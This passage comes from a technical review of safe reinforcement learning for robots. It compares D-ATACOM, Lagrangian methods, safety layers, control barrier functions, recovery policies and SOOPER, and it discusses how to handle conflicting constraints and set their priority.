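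Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, use a similar arrangement for a simulated four-legged robot. They store safe and unsafe examples separately and mix them in a fixed ratio, so that the network keeps training on falls even when the robot has almost stopped falling.

### When the same action means something else

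A learning algorithm can treat ATACOM as part of the robot only while the constraints stay fixed. With β = 3, as in the earlier worked example, a robot that requests 1 m/s toward a limit moves at 0.33 m/s if the limit is 0.1 m away and at 0.96 m/s if it is 0.5 m away. If training moves the learned limit from 0.1 m to 0.5 m ahead of the robot, the same request produces the higher speed. The store still holds the old results, and the algorithm would learn from them as if they were current.

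D-ATACOM's remedy concerns the critic, the network Q that estimates how much reward will follow a command. Let M be ATACOM's mapping from the requested action a to the executed control u. The algorithm stores u and trains Q(s, u) instead of Q(s, a). The robot's physical response to u is the same whatever the current constraint, so old data remain usable. To improve the policy, the algorithm passes the gradient back through the mapping:

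∇_θ J = ∇_u Q(s, u) · ∇_a M(s, a) · ∇_θ π_θ(s), with u = M(s, a)

The first factor shows which change in the executed control would earn more reward. The second shows how much a change in the requested control changes the executed control under the current constraint, and the third shows how the policy's parameters θ affect the request. If ATACOM passes on 33% of the speed toward a limit, the gradient in that direction also shrinks to 33%.

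One dependence on the constraint remains, because SAC also rewards randomness in the executed control, and a tighter constraint reduces this randomness. Günster and colleagues argue that the effect is negligible in practice because SAC gives this bonus a small weight and the critic adapts quickly.

A result in *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) supports training the critic on executed commands. A critic trained this way estimates the value of the policy together with its safety filter, while one trained on proposed commands generally doesn't, because it pairs each proposed command with the next state that the executed command produced.

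Passing the gradient through the mapping is more debatable. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, studied filters that replace an unsafe action with the closest safe one. Many unsafe actions are replaced by the same safe action, so small changes to the requested action in some directions have no effect, and the gradient in those directions is zero. They compared passing the gradient through the filter with treating the filter as part of the environment, on four simulated control tasks with seven training runs each. With TD3, which trains a deterministic policy, the version that used the filter's gradient often did worse, and several runs failed to converge. Adding a loss on the gap between the requested and the safe action fixed this. The improved version generally matched or beat treating the filter as part of the environment, but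 took 3 to 12 times as long to compute.

ATACOM's mapping shrinks the gradient toward a limit but doesn't remove it. In the worked example, only 3% of the gradient is left 1 cm from a limit, so a policy that keeps pushing against the limit gets little information about how to stop. Markgraf and colleagues did not test SAC or ATACOM, and their filters did not change during training. If the constraint changes, treating the mapping as part of the environment brings back the problem of outdated data, at least for algorithms that reuse old experience.

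### One training step of D-ATACOM

Put together, a training step runs as follows:

1. The network computes μ and σ for the current state, which give the constraint CVaR − δ and, by differentiation, its slope.
2. The policy proposes an action, and ATACOM converts it into a control using this constraint and the robot's model.
3. The robot executes the control. The algorithm stores the result, and stores it again among the failures if k was positive.
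4. The algorithm draws a batch from both stores and updates V_F, the critic and the policy.

At the end of each episode, it also updates δ.

### Cartpole, navigation and air hockey

Günster and colleagues tested D-ATACOM in three simulated tasks. They chose each method's settings using 10 random seeds per configuration, then ran the final comparison with 25 seeds. Unconstrained SAC served as a reference. The other four baselines, LagSAC, WCSAC, PPOLag and RCPO, use the Lagrangian method described earlier. WCSAC applies it to the average of the worst costs. PPOLag and RCPO trained for two million steps, and the other methods trained for one million.

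In the cartpole task, the cart had to bring the tip of an upright pole to a goal near the other end of a rail without letting the pole drop below horizontal. D-ATACOM learned fastest among the methods that kept violations small. SAC and RCPO earned more reward but did little to enforce the limit on the pole's angle.

The result depended heavily on the budget. D-ATACOM used a budget of 40 in the main comparison, while the four Lagrangian baselines used 5. With a budget of 5 or 0.1, D-ATACOM kept the pole balanced at the start and never went to the goal. One fall produces a long series of violations, so it couldn't meet the budget while moving, and δ shrank toward zero. WCSAC was less sensitive to the budget, since a larger weight on the cost discourages violations without forbidding them. An engineer may prefer a robot that stays put to one that breaks the limit, but they have to know roughly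 what budget is achievable before training starts.

D-ATACOM had its clearest advantage in the navigation task. A TIAGo++ had to cross a room in which a second robot, a Fetch, drove to random targets, waved its arm and did not react to the TIAGo++. The policy received the position and velocity of the Fetch's hand but not its joint angles, so it did not have the exact position of the rest of the arm. The constraint covered the distance to each of the Fetch's joints and to the walls. D-ATACOM was safer and better at reaching the goal than every baseline, and it was the only method that learned to actively move out of the way, for example by driving backward.

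Günster and colleagues attribute this to the controller's use of both the constraint's gradient and a model of the motion, which together let it respond to the other robot's velocity. They suspect the Lagrangian methods got stuck because the reward favored moving straight toward the goal while the cost required a detour.

In an air hockey task, a planar arm with three joints, controlled through acceleration, had to hit a puck into a goal while staying within joint position and velocity limits and keeping the mallet off the sides of the table. D-ATACOM was safer than the Lagrangian baselines but learned more slowly and finished with a lower return. A good shot is possible without breaking any limit, so the task is comparatively easy for methods that learn from penalties, whereas D-ATACOM had to expand its safe region step by step. That region shrank to a small patch of the table early in training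 and covered most of the arm's half only at the end. It remained poorly estimated in the corners because the policy rarely went there.

D-ATACOM's return was lower partly because some pucks started close to the edge. LagSAC and WCSAC broke the limits to hit these pucks, while D-ATACOM hit them cautiously or badly. When the researchers left out these starting positions, D-ATACOM's return improved more than the other two methods' returns, but their violations fell more than D-ATACOM's.

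The same task also shows how much a long-term constraint matters. The original ATACOM performed slightly better than D-ATACOM when its hand-written constraints accounted for the arm's braking, but it violated constraints about as badly as unconstrained SAC when they covered only the present state. SafeLayerTD3, which uses supervised learning to predict how each action changes the constraint at the next step, also did poorly at keeping the arm safe. Another baseline, which learned a control barrier function together with the policy, reached a similar return to D-ATACOM but converged more slowly and to a less safe policy.

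### Unsafe states and known limits

Günster and colleagues acknowledge that the robot has to visit unsafe states to learn V_F, which makes training directly on a real robot difficult. They expect that an existing dataset and some training in advance would greatly reduce the early violations, but all their experiments started from scratch. The simulator also provided a detailed learning signal, using a formula to compute at every step how far the robot was beyond a limit. According to Günster, such a signal isn't always available in real applications. A contact sensor, for instance, reports a collision only once it has happened.

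They also did not test learned constraints together with known ones. In the air hockey task, one learned function had to cover the joint limits, the velocity limits and the edges of the table, although formulas for all three were available. This may partly explain why D-ATACOM failed on air hockey with the seven-joint arm, a task the original ATACOM had learned with hand-written constraints. According to Günster, D-ATACOM overestimated the danger in this much larger space and became too cautious to play.

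In principle, an engineer could add the known limits to ATACOM's list of constraints, next to CVaR − δ. Günster suggests another combination, which adds a learned linear correction for long-term safety to a known limit on the current state. This might give better gradients than V_F, which is flat at zero wherever no violations are expected under the policy.

### Learning the constraint directly

If limiting the present state is enough to keep the robot safe, learning the constraint's long-term value, V_F, is unnecessary. In July 2026, Magliano and colleagues tested this in planar air hockey with directional constraints, using 15 seeds. They used velocity control so that the arm could stop at a limit without needing room to brake. A network learned the constraint and its uncertainty instead of V_F. The constraint is easier to learn because each observed state comes with its correct value,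 whereas the target for V_F includes the network's own estimate for the next state.

When the researchers replaced only V_F, performance was about the same but violations increased. They then also fixed δ and removed the warm-up, an initial phase in which the arm moves without constraints to collect data. This version learned faster and more safely than all the others they compared. Magliano and colleagues attribute the safety gain mainly to the shorter unconstrained phase. Direct learning helps indirectly, because the constraint becomes accurate quickly enough for the arm to do without a warm-up.

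They recommend direct learning only where long-term safety is not a concern, which excludes the arm under acceleration control, the cartpole, and a robot that can be boxed in. The fixed threshold δ also has to be chosen well. In a separate comparison with five seeds per value, a higher δ led to more violations but gave the arm more room to explore early in training.

### Long-term constraints in late 2026

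Two methods from October 2026 also learn a long-term constraint during policy training, but define "long-term" differently. Ju and colleagues predict whether a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, will fall within a fixed number of steps. In simulation, a horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, worked best under unfamiliar disturbances, while 50 steps was harder to learn and made the filter too cautious. They also use CVaR differently, training several networks and averaging the most pessimistic predictions. This makes the robot careful where the networks disagree, as they tend to in unfamiliar states. The single Gaussian in D-ATACOM describes how much outcomes vary in the data, and it may give a wrong prediction with low uncertainty for a state the robot has never visited.

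*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) learns to predict the highest violation that will follow an action if the robot acts as safely as possible afterwards. A second network learns to change the policy's action as little as necessary to keep this value below zero or, if no action is safe, to choose the one with the smallest predicted violation. In a simple test, a point had to stay between −1 and 1 and could accelerate or brake at no more than 1. Of 4,096 random starting states, 350 left too little room to brake. FAITH braked immediately in those cases and kept the point within these limits in all the others.

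FAITH treats its changing filter as part of the environment, the approach D-ATACOM had to abandon. This works because the policy learns only from fresh data and the filter stays fixed during each policy update. In a simulated driving task, training without the filter lowered the average return from 19.2 to 9.0.

FAITH kept a simulated humanoid with 29 joints out of protected areas in 99.95% of 4,096 walking runs, compared with 80.4% without a filter, and retained 97% of the return. A hand-written filter based on a much simpler model of the robot achieved 99.71% with almost the same return. Both filters were less reliable when the robot was pushed at the start. FAITH was safe in 85.5% of those runs and the best hand-written filter in 84.5%. FAITH has no formal guarantee, and its demonstrations on a real humanoid produced no safety statistics.

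In FAITH, the formula for the protected area stays fixed and training supplies only the long-term consequences, much as in D-ATACOM. Neither FAITH nor the method of Ju and colleagues enforces separate, known state limits alongside the learned constraint. FAITH clips every command to a fixed range, but this limits only the command.

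## Choosing among other enforcement methods

ATACOM requires a model of how the robot moves and a constraint function with a reliable gradient. An engineer may have neither, for example when the only safety signal is a contact sensor or the policy turns camera images directly into actions. Lagrangian methods and recovery policies can work in these cases, but they allow constraint violations. Safety layers and control barrier functions use much the same information as ATACOM but correct the policy's action differently.

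### Lagrangian methods

The Lagrangian method described earlier can handle several costs at once. Suppose the policy π earns an expected total reward R(π) and causes expected total costs C₁(π), …, C_m(π), with budgets b₁, …, b_m. The method looks for

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0:  R(π) − Σᵢ λᵢ(Cᵢ(π) − bᵢ)

After each policy update, every weight λᵢ changes by η(Cᵢ − bᵢ), where η is a small step size, but never falls below zero.

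With η = 0.1 and a budget of 1, a measured cost of 6 raises a weight from 2 to 2.5. If the cost then drops to 0.2, the weight falls by only 0.08 per update, so the policy stays overcautious for about six updates, until the weight is back at 2. The policy may then exceed the budget again. *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) lists such oscillations among the method's known weaknesses, along with its sensitivity to settings. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) reports that the starting weight strongly affected its Lagrangian baseline. The best value ranged from 10 in a maze with camera images to 5,000 in a simple navigation task.

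Hand-specified and learned constraints are handled in the same way, because their costs only have to be measurable. A joint-limit cost can be 1 whenever q exceeds q_max, and a spill cost can be 1 whenever a classifier's output k is positive. Each cost can have its own budget and weight. The method doesn't need a model of the robot or the gradient of k, and it adds no computation after training. However, the policy has to exceed even a joint limit during training to learn to respect it.

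### Constrained training of vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model is a large policy that takes camera images and a text instruction and outputs robot actions. There is no convenient formula for computing k from such input, which makes a measured cost attractive. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used the Lagrangian method to train such a model in simulated homes, with safety rules written by hand. The robot must not get stuck in corners, hit obstacles it saw earlier but no longer sees, damage fragile objects near its target, knock down precariously placed objects, or touch dangerous equipment such as a hot stove. Breaking a rule adds a cost of 1 at the step where it happens, or at the last step of the sequence if the rule is about a sequence of events.

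The comparison method, FLaRe, fine-tunes the same kind of model for task success without a safety constraint.

| Task | Success, unconstrained | Success, constrained | Cost, unconstrained | Cost, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% | 86.5% | 12.4 | 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2% | 92.8% | 7.1 | 0.4 |
| Find and pick up an object | 60.5% | 63.7% | 43.4 | 8.1 |

The total cost across the three tasks fell by 84%, and the success rate rose slightly in each. But in the hardest task the finished policy still had a cost of 8.1, which means it repeatedly violated the constraints.

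Tayal and Nambi try to avoid the constant trade-off between reward and cost. They train a critic to estimate whether the robot can still stay safe after the policy's action, using the same kind of reachability calculation as the latent safety filter. If the critic estimates that it can, the policy learns only from the reward. Otherwise, the policy learns only to make its actions safer, and a weight adjusted according to a cost budget sets the strength of this correction.

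The critic needs a safety margin for every image, which Tayal and Nambi obtain by combining hand-set weights with learned judgements. For two of their navigation tasks, a separate vision-language model scores each image from 0 to 1 on five questions:

| Question | Weight |
|---|---|
| How close is the nearest obstacle? | 5 |
| Is the robot touching an obstacle? | 5 |
| Is the robot moving toward an obstacle? | 4 |
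| How little room is there to manoeuvre? | 3 |
| How much of the obstacle is hidden? | 2 |

For example, scores of 0.8, 0, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5 give a severity of 8.8 out of 19. A logistic regression uses these severities to set the threshold between safe and unsafe. It is fitted to one label per episode, which records whether anything unsafe happened, so nobody has to label individual images.

Across five navigation and manipulation tasks, this method averaged 57% lower cost than SafeVLA and a success rate 13 percentage points higher. Nothing blocks unsafe actions during training, and the finished policy runs without a safety filter to correct its remaining mistakes.

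*SafeDojo* (2026) moves the constrained training into a world model that predicts video from the robot's actions. It estimates task progress from the predicted images and collision risk from the model's internal state. The policy can then learn from predicted collisions instead of real ones, but it learns to avoid only the hazards that the world model predicts. *VLSA* (2025) avoids constrained training because retraining a large model is expensive and a penalty makes safety a soft objective. It leaves the model unchanged and adds an explicit constraint layer that operates while the robot is running.

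### Safety layers

In its simplest form, such a layer predicts the constraint's value one control step ahead with a linear estimate:

k(s′) ≈ k(s) + g(s)ᵀa

The vector g(s) describes how much each component of the action changes k in one step. If the predicted value is positive, the layer chooses the closest action that brings it down to zero:

a_safe = a − max(0, (k(s) + gᵀa)/(gᵀg)) g

Suppose a robot receives 30 commands per second and is 2 cm from a limit in the x direction. The policy outputs a velocity of (1, −1) m/s. One step at 1 m/s covers 3.3 cm, so the predicted k is 1.3 cm. The layer reduces the x component to 0.6 m/s, which takes the robot to the limit, and leaves the y component at −1 m/s.

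For a written constraint, the engineer can compute g as J(s)G(s) times the length of the step, using the slope and the robot's model, and add any drift to k(s). For a learned one, a network can estimate g from recorded actions and the changes in k that followed, without a model of the robot, as in SafeLayerTD3. The formula above handles one constraint at a time. If correcting for the wall pushes the robot toward a person, the layer has to solve a small optimisation problem with both constraints.

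The layer intervenes very late, so errors in g matter. If the robot in the example moves 20% farther per step than estimated, it ends up 4 mm past the limit. The layer also needs a k that changes gradually, because a contact sensor that jumps from 0 to 1 gives g = 0 until the collision.

Under acceleration control, predicting only one step ahead can leave a joint too little time to brake before its position limit. This probably contributed to SafeLayerTD3's poor safety in planar air hockey. Giving the safety layer the corrected constraint ζ(k) + k̇ can help.

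### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function limits the speed of approach in the same way as the correction ζ(k) + k̇ ≤ 0. With h = −k, it requires

ḣ ≥ −α(h)

where α, like ζ, is zero at zero and increases from there. To find a control that meets this condition for every constraint, the controller solves a quadratic program at each step:

minimise ‖u − a‖² over u

subject to Jᵢ(s)f(s) + Jᵢ(s)G(s)u ≤ αᵢ(−kᵢ(s)) for every constraint i, and u_min ≤ u ≤ u_max

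The solution is the allowed control closest to the one the policy outputs. If an obstacle is moving, the left-hand side also includes its contribution to the drift. Like ATACOM, the program takes as inputs the values and slopes of the constraints and a control-affine model.

In the worked example for ATACOM, the robot is 0.1 m from a written limit and 0.2 m from a learned limit around a person, and it requests (1, −1). With α(h) = 3h, where the 3 is per second, the program allows at most 0.3 m/s toward the first limit and 0.6 m/s toward the second. The result, (0.3, −0.6), is close to ATACOM's (0.33, −0.64). Other requests show how the methods differ. For a single limit 0.1 m away, with the linear function and β = 3 in both methods, the robot approaches at these speeds:

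| Requested speed | Barrier program | ATACOM |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m/s | 0.20 m/s | 0.06 m/s |
| 1 m/s | 0.30 m/s | 0.29 m/s |
| 2 m/s | 0.30 m/s | 0.57 m/s |

The barrier program imposes a maximum speed, while ATACOM passes on a fixed fraction of what the policy outputs. The program also leaves motion away from a limit unchanged, which ATACOM does only with directional constraints.

### Learned barriers and learned model corrections

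A learned distance adds one row to the program, just as a hand-specified joint limit does. However, a valid barrier must both separate safe from unsafe states and leave the robot enough control to satisfy the barrier condition. A plain distance does not meet the second requirement under acceleration control.

One remedy is to train a network for h with a loss that penalises three kinds of error:

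- h is negative in a state labelled safe;
- h is positive in a state labelled unsafe;
- even the best control within the motors' limits gives ḣ < −α(h).

The third check takes little computation when each motor has its own limits. Because ḣ is linear in u, the best control sets every motor that affects h to one of its limits. Liu and colleagues leave the constraint design problem open and point to learned barriers that account for motor limits as one approach. However, training these barriers checks the condition only at sampled states, so it may fail between them.

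Data can also correct the robot's model while the constraint stays written. The software compares the measured rate of change of k with the model's prediction and fits the difference as p(s) + r(s)u. The row in the program becomes

J(s)f(s) + p(s) + (J(s)G(s) + r(s))u ≤ α(−k(s)) − ε

where ε is a bound on the remaining error. The row is still linear in u, so the same solver works. Suppose a robot with a heavy load drifts toward a wall 0.05 m/s faster than its model predicts. With a remaining error of up to 0.02 m/s, the maximum commanded approach speed in the example drops from 0.30 to 0.23 m/s. The written limit and the learned distance to a person can both use this correction, each with its own p, r and ε.

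### ATACOM and barrier programs on a quadrotor

Liu and colleagues compared ATACOM with barrier programs on the simulated quadrotor mentioned earlier, a model of the small Crazyflie drone. The drone had to follow a target along a figure of eight without hitting the walls. They trained policies in an ideal simulator and in one with random disturbances to the drone's translation. They solved the barrier program with two solvers, OSQP and CvxpyLayers, the second of which also supplies the gradient of the solution, so the learning algorithm can take the correction into account. They measured the final policy's reward, the share of safe episodes over all of training, and the computing time per action.

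They report that ATACOM was safer and more robust to disturbances than the barrier method. They attribute this to ATACOM adjusting an action as the drone approaches the boundary, whereas the program changes it only after a violation. This explanation makes more sense if "violation" means breaking the barrier condition rather than crossing the boundary, because a barrier program limits the approach speed before the drone reaches the boundary. A request to approach slowly does not break that condition, so the program leaves it unchanged, as in the first row of the table above. ATACOM slows the same request, which leaves more room for a gust of wind.

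But a smaller β would also make the barrier program more cautious. With β = 0.5 per second, it would allow only 0.05 m/s at 0.1 m from the limit, slightly less than ATACOM in that row. The comparison therefore depends on how well Liu and colleagues tuned the baseline. They list the settings for their other learning experiments but not for the quadrotor, and they do not say how they chose α or whether they tried several values. They also print the program without α. That version would forbid any approach to a limit, even from far away, but it may be shorthand, since their general definition of a barrier function includes α. The result is a reason to try ATACOM on a similar task, but it is weak evidence that barrier functions are less safe in general.

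ATACOM was also faster, because it uses an explicit formula, whereas the program needs an iterative solver. Differentiating through the formula also takes less computation. Liu and colleagues call the benefit in training marginal. It saved about 7 minutes in 5 hours, since the learning algorithm took most of the time. The difference could matter more on a small onboard computer that must produce hundreds of commands a second.

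### Recovery policies

A recovery policy takes over when the normal policy's action looks too risky. In Recovery RL, a network estimates the discounted probability of a future violation:

Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c)γE[Q_risk(s′, a′)]

The cost c is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 otherwise. If a proposed action's estimated risk, Q_risk, exceeds a threshold ε, the robot discards the action and follows a second policy trained only to reduce that risk. This method requires neither the constraint's gradient nor a prior model of the robot.

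The discount factor and the threshold together determine how early the recovery policy takes over. On the real robot, Thananjeyan and colleagues used γ = 0.55 and ε = 0.05. A violation certain to happen in five steps has a risk value of 0.55⁵ ≈ 0.050, just above the threshold, but at six steps the value is 0.028 and the normal policy stays in control. If the robot needs more than five steps to get out of danger, the recovery policy takes over too late.

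Written and learned constraints both enter through c. In a simulated task where a gripper had to remove one block from a group, a written rule counted a tilt of 15° or more in any block as a violation. On the real robot, a neural network recognised collisions from the robot's sensor readings and joint positions.

The risk estimate and the recovery policy are trained in advance on examples of violations, which people can produce under supervision. The data for the block task contained 20,000 recorded steps, 363 of them unsafe. About 1,000 steps were enough for good results, but performance fell sharply without this advance training. During training, the algorithm stores the action that the normal policy proposed, even when the robot executed a recovery action, so the policy learns what follows from its own proposals. Without this relabelling, the robot rarely completed the task.

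Thananjeyan and colleagues compared Recovery RL with five safe learning algorithms in six simulated tasks, after tuning all of them. They divided the number of successes by the number of violations, adding one to each to avoid division by zero. Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. They then tested it on a da Vinci surgical research robot, which had to use camera images to bring its tip within 2 mm of a target without touching obstacles. On the robot, they compared it only with an unconstrained algorithm and a Lagrangian one. Over three runs per method, its ratio was three times that of the better of the two.

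This ratio measures efficiency more than safety. A robot with 100 successes and 10 violations scores 9.2, and one with 1,000 successes and 100 violations scores 9.9. The remaining violations had different causes in the two tasks. In the block task, at least 95% happened while the recovery policy was already in control, so it had taken over too late or chosen poor actions. On the surgical robot, none happened while the recovery policy was in control, which means the risk estimate had missed the danger and a better recovery policy would not have helped.

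Later methods, such as the latent safety filter, estimate the risk differently but still rely on a second policy that works in dangerous states.

### Falling back on a policy that is already safe

SOOPER, the method in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), starts with a cautious fallback policy that already meets the cost budget, rather than learning one from scratch. This policy can come from a simulator or from recorded data, although the recording for one navigation task contained two million steps.

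At step t, the new policy may act only if

(discounted cost so far) + γᵗ Q_c(s, a) < d

where d is the budget and Q_c estimates the future cost if the cautious policy takes over after action a. The estimate includes a penalty wherever several learned models of the robot's motion disagree. Suppose the budget is 10, the robot has already used 4, and γᵗ = 0.8. In a familiar area with Q_c = 5, the total is 8 and the new policy continues. In an unfamiliar area where the penalty raises Q_c to 8, the total is 10.4 and the cautious policy takes over.

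The new policy trains inside the learned model. A simulated episode ends when the cautious policy would take over, and the final reward is a low estimate of the reward the cautious policy would still collect. The new policy therefore learns to avoid a takeover when it can collect more reward without exceeding the budget.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SOOPER keeps the expected cost within the budget in every training episode. The proof assumes a safe starting policy, known limits on how abruptly the motion and costs can change, and learned models whose error bounds hold. In simulation, SOOPER stayed within the budget throughout training in all five tasks in which the robot's dynamics differed from those used to obtain the starting policy. Wendl and colleagues also trained a real remote-controlled car, at 60 commands per second, to reach a goal behind three tyres.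 Over five runs, the car earned roughly twice the reward of the starting policy and stayed within the budget.

For a robot without a good formula for its constraints, this improves considerably on learning from collisions. But the guarantee limits the average total cost, so it can still allow a single hard contact. Wendl and colleagues leave constraints on the probability of entering particular states to future work. SOOPER also treats a hand-specified limit as just another cost.

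### Matching the method to the constraint

Per-step guarantees can make exploration overly cautious, as Magliano and colleagues note, so an engineer may want to reserve them for the limits that matter most. A barrier program or ATACOM could enforce the joint limits and the distance to a person, while a Lagrangian penalty discourages spills that only a camera can detect. The known limits keep their per-step guarantees, and the policy learns by trial and error only where mistakes are tolerable.

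| Method | Model needed | Gradient of k needed | Violations in training | Computation while running | Guarantee | Suitable situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian | No | No | Yes, the policy learns from them | None added | At best an average budget for the finished policy | Training in simulation, with costs that are easy to measure but hard to model |
| Safety layer | No, if data supply the linear estimate | Only the effect of the action on k | Few if the estimate is accurate, though collecting data may cause some | One formula, or a small program for several constraints | None with a learned estimate | Velocity control and a gradually changing k |
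| Barrier program | Yes, control-affine | Yes | Small ones from model errors and discrete steps | A quadratic program at each step | Per-step, if the model and barriers are valid and the program has a solution | Several known limits, with little change to safe actions |
| Recovery RL | No, though a learned one can help | No | Fewer, but it needs examples in advance | A risk network, and sometimes planning | None | Violations that a person can stage safely |
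| SOOPER | Learned during training | No | Within an average budget | A cost network at each step | Budget throughout training, with high probability | Improving a cautious policy on a real robot that can tolerate minor contacts |
| ATACOM | Yes, control-affine | Yes | Small ones from model errors and discrete steps | Matrix operations | Per-step, under the assumptions of its safety theorem | Known limits and learned distances on a robot with a good model |

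## Conflicting constraints, wrong models and other failures

The per-step guarantees of ATACOM and barrier programs assume that a safe control exists, that the constraint functions are accurate and that the robot moves as its model predicts. Any of these assumptions can fail on a real robot. If the right quantities are logged, most of these failures show up in the data, often before the robot touches anything.

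### A robot between a wall and a person

Suppose a robot moves along a rail under velocity control. To its right is a wall, with the written constraint k₁ = x − x_max. To its left is a person, and a network estimates the distance d to them, which gives k₂ = 0.10 − d. The person walks toward the robot at 0.5 m/s. Let w be the slack at the wall and p the slack at the person, and count the velocity u as positive toward the wall. With a gain of 3 per second, a barrier program requires

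u ≤ 3w (wall)

u ≥ 0.5 − 3p (person)

If w = 0.10 m and p = 0.05 m, the robot may approach the wall at no more than 0.30 m/s but must retreat from the person at 0.35 m/s or more. It could meet either condition alone, but no speed meets both.

The two conditions are compatible as long as w + p is at least 0.5/3 ≈ 0.17 m. The robot can't change this sum, because any distance it gains on one side it loses on the other. The sum shrinks at 0.5 m/s, so the program stops having a solution a third of a second before the robot has no room left. With a gain of 10 per second, the conflict would start only when 5 cm were left, a tenth of a second before the sum reached zero.

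Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames (2025), in *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems*, give a general test. Write each condition as gᵢᵀu ≤ bᵢ, where gᵢ is the constraint's gradient with respect to the controls. The conditions conflict exactly when some weights λᵢ ≥ 0 give

Σᵢ λᵢgᵢ = 0 and Σᵢ λᵢbᵢ < 0

In the rail example, the wall constraint has g = 1 and b = 0.30, and the person constraint has g = −1 and b = −0.35. With both weights equal to 1, the gradients cancel and the b values add up to −0.05, so the constraints conflict by 0.05 m/s and no velocity satisfies both.

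When more limits are active than the robot has controls, their gradients are always linearly dependent, which breaks an assumption of ATACOM's safety theorem. By this test, though, the limits conflict only if their gradients also oppose each other. Two height limits that both push an arm upward don't conflict as long as the motors can lift it fast enough.

Cohen and colleagues prove that fixed upper and lower limits on a set of quantities can never conflict if there are as many quantities as controls and the robot can steer each quantity independently. The 14 joint limits of a seven-joint arm are an example. The result doesn't cover motor limits or a person who walks toward the robot.

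In *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) treat motor limits as bounds alongside the safety constraints. When several constraints act along the same control direction, a solution exists only if the largest lower bound is no higher than the smallest upper bound. For linear systems, they turn this condition into a linear program that chooses suitable gains and checks a whole region of states before the robot runs.

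Suppose the robot on the rail can move at no more than 0.4 m/s. When p falls below 0.033 m, it can't retreat fast enough even if there is no wall. *Ontology-Compiled Control Barrier Functions for Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (2026) logs this as a single-constraint failure, separately from a conflict, in which the robot could satisfy each constraint on its own but not all of them together. A single-constraint failure calls for a larger margin, a stronger motor or a better constraint function. For example, *V-OCBF* (2025) learns a barrier that accounts for the motors' limits, and its filter rarely failed to find a solution. A conflict calls for more room or a decision about which constraint to relax.

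### Least squares, priority or stopping

A barrier program without a solution returns no control at all. ATACOM always returns one, because its pseudoinverse falls back on a least-squares compromise. Liu and colleagues count this as an advantage, but the compromise isn't necessarily a good one. On the rail, with w = 0.10 m, p = 0.05 m, β = 3 per metre and a policy that requests no motion, ATACOM retreats at 0.40 m/s. This uses up the larger slack faster, until both reach zero together. From then on, the possible responses are:

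| Response | Speed toward the wall | Intrusion into the wall's margin | Intrusion into the person's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.25 m/s | 0.25 m/s | 0.25 m/s |
| Person has priority | 0.50 m/s | 0.50 m/s | none |
| Wall has priority | 0 | none | 0.50 m/s |
| Stop | 0 | none | 0.50 m/s |

The least-squares response breaks both constraints. ATACOM's correction term doesn't help, because it responds to the difference between the two violations, which is zero. The problem is visible in the virtual controls before either constraint is broken. As both slacks shrink from 5 cm to 1 cm, the virtual controls grow from about 1.5 to 8 m/s, far faster than the robot moves.

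Least squares also gives a one-centimetre violation the same weight whether it involves a wall or a person. It is better to rank constraints by the harm that breaking them would cause. The motors' limits come first only because software cannot override them. The person comes next, because a damaged robot can be repaired. Joint stops, the robot's own body and furniture follow, and the task comes last. On the rail, the learned constraint therefore outranks the hand-specified one, even though it is less accurate.

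That inaccuracy is a reason to limit how far the learned constraint can move the robot. If the network wrongly reports a person and the learned constraint has strict priority over the wall limit, the robot drives into the wall. The engineer can set the software limit 5 cm in front of the real wall, let the robot use those 5 cm to avoid a person, and then stop it. At 0.5 m/s this gives the robot only a tenth of a second more to move away, but a false reading then does no damage. The priority order also changes if somebody may be standing behind the limit, for instance when it marks the edge of another person's workspace.

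Stopping has the same effect on the rail as giving the wall priority, but it doesn't depend on the network or the solver, so it is the right response when either may be faulty. Stopping can be wrong if the arm has already pinned someone against a table, because a locked arm keeps the person pinned.

Safety constraints can also give different priorities to different parts of a person's body. *Proactive Hierarchical Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Prioritization in Close Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Maithani, Arab and colleagues, 2025) ranks the head above the hand. Its barrier program strictly enforces the head's constraint but allows the hand's to be relaxed, with a penalty proportional to the square of the relaxation. In tests on a Franka arm with a body-tracking camera, the robot consistently avoided the head, but a slowly approaching hand could touch the robot.

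Those contacts are partly a result of the squared penalty, which is almost zero for small relaxations. The program therefore also reduces the hand's margin to track the task better, even when the head isn't involved. The proof shows that the relaxed program has a solution whenever the original one does. It doesn't cover the case in which the head approaches faster than the joints can move, where neither program has a solution. *Dexterous Safe Control for Humanoids in Cluttered Environments* (2025) describes a similar problem on humanoids, where a relaxed filter with badly tuned weights can allow large violations in order to follow the task.

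Penalties proportional to the violation, rather than to its square, avoid small, unnecessary relaxations. In the first state on the rail, with weights of 1,000 for the person and 100 for the wall, linear penalties give u = 0.35 m/s, which meets the person's condition exactly and breaks only the wall's. Squared penalties with the same weights give about 0.345 m/s and break both conditions.

In *ElastiQP*, Morton, Arrizabalaga and colleagues (2026) built a fast solver that penalizes constraint violations linearly. If the constraints are compatible and the penalty weights are high enough, it gives the same solution as the strict problem, which allows no violations. They replayed stored control problems for a 28-joint humanoid after tightening one constraint until it conflicted with others. Their solver violated one constraint, while two solvers that use squared penalties violated 28 and 29.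 It took 0.05 milliseconds on average when it could start from the previous solution. The control rate allows one millisecond, but one standard solver took 96 milliseconds to report that the strict problem had no solution.

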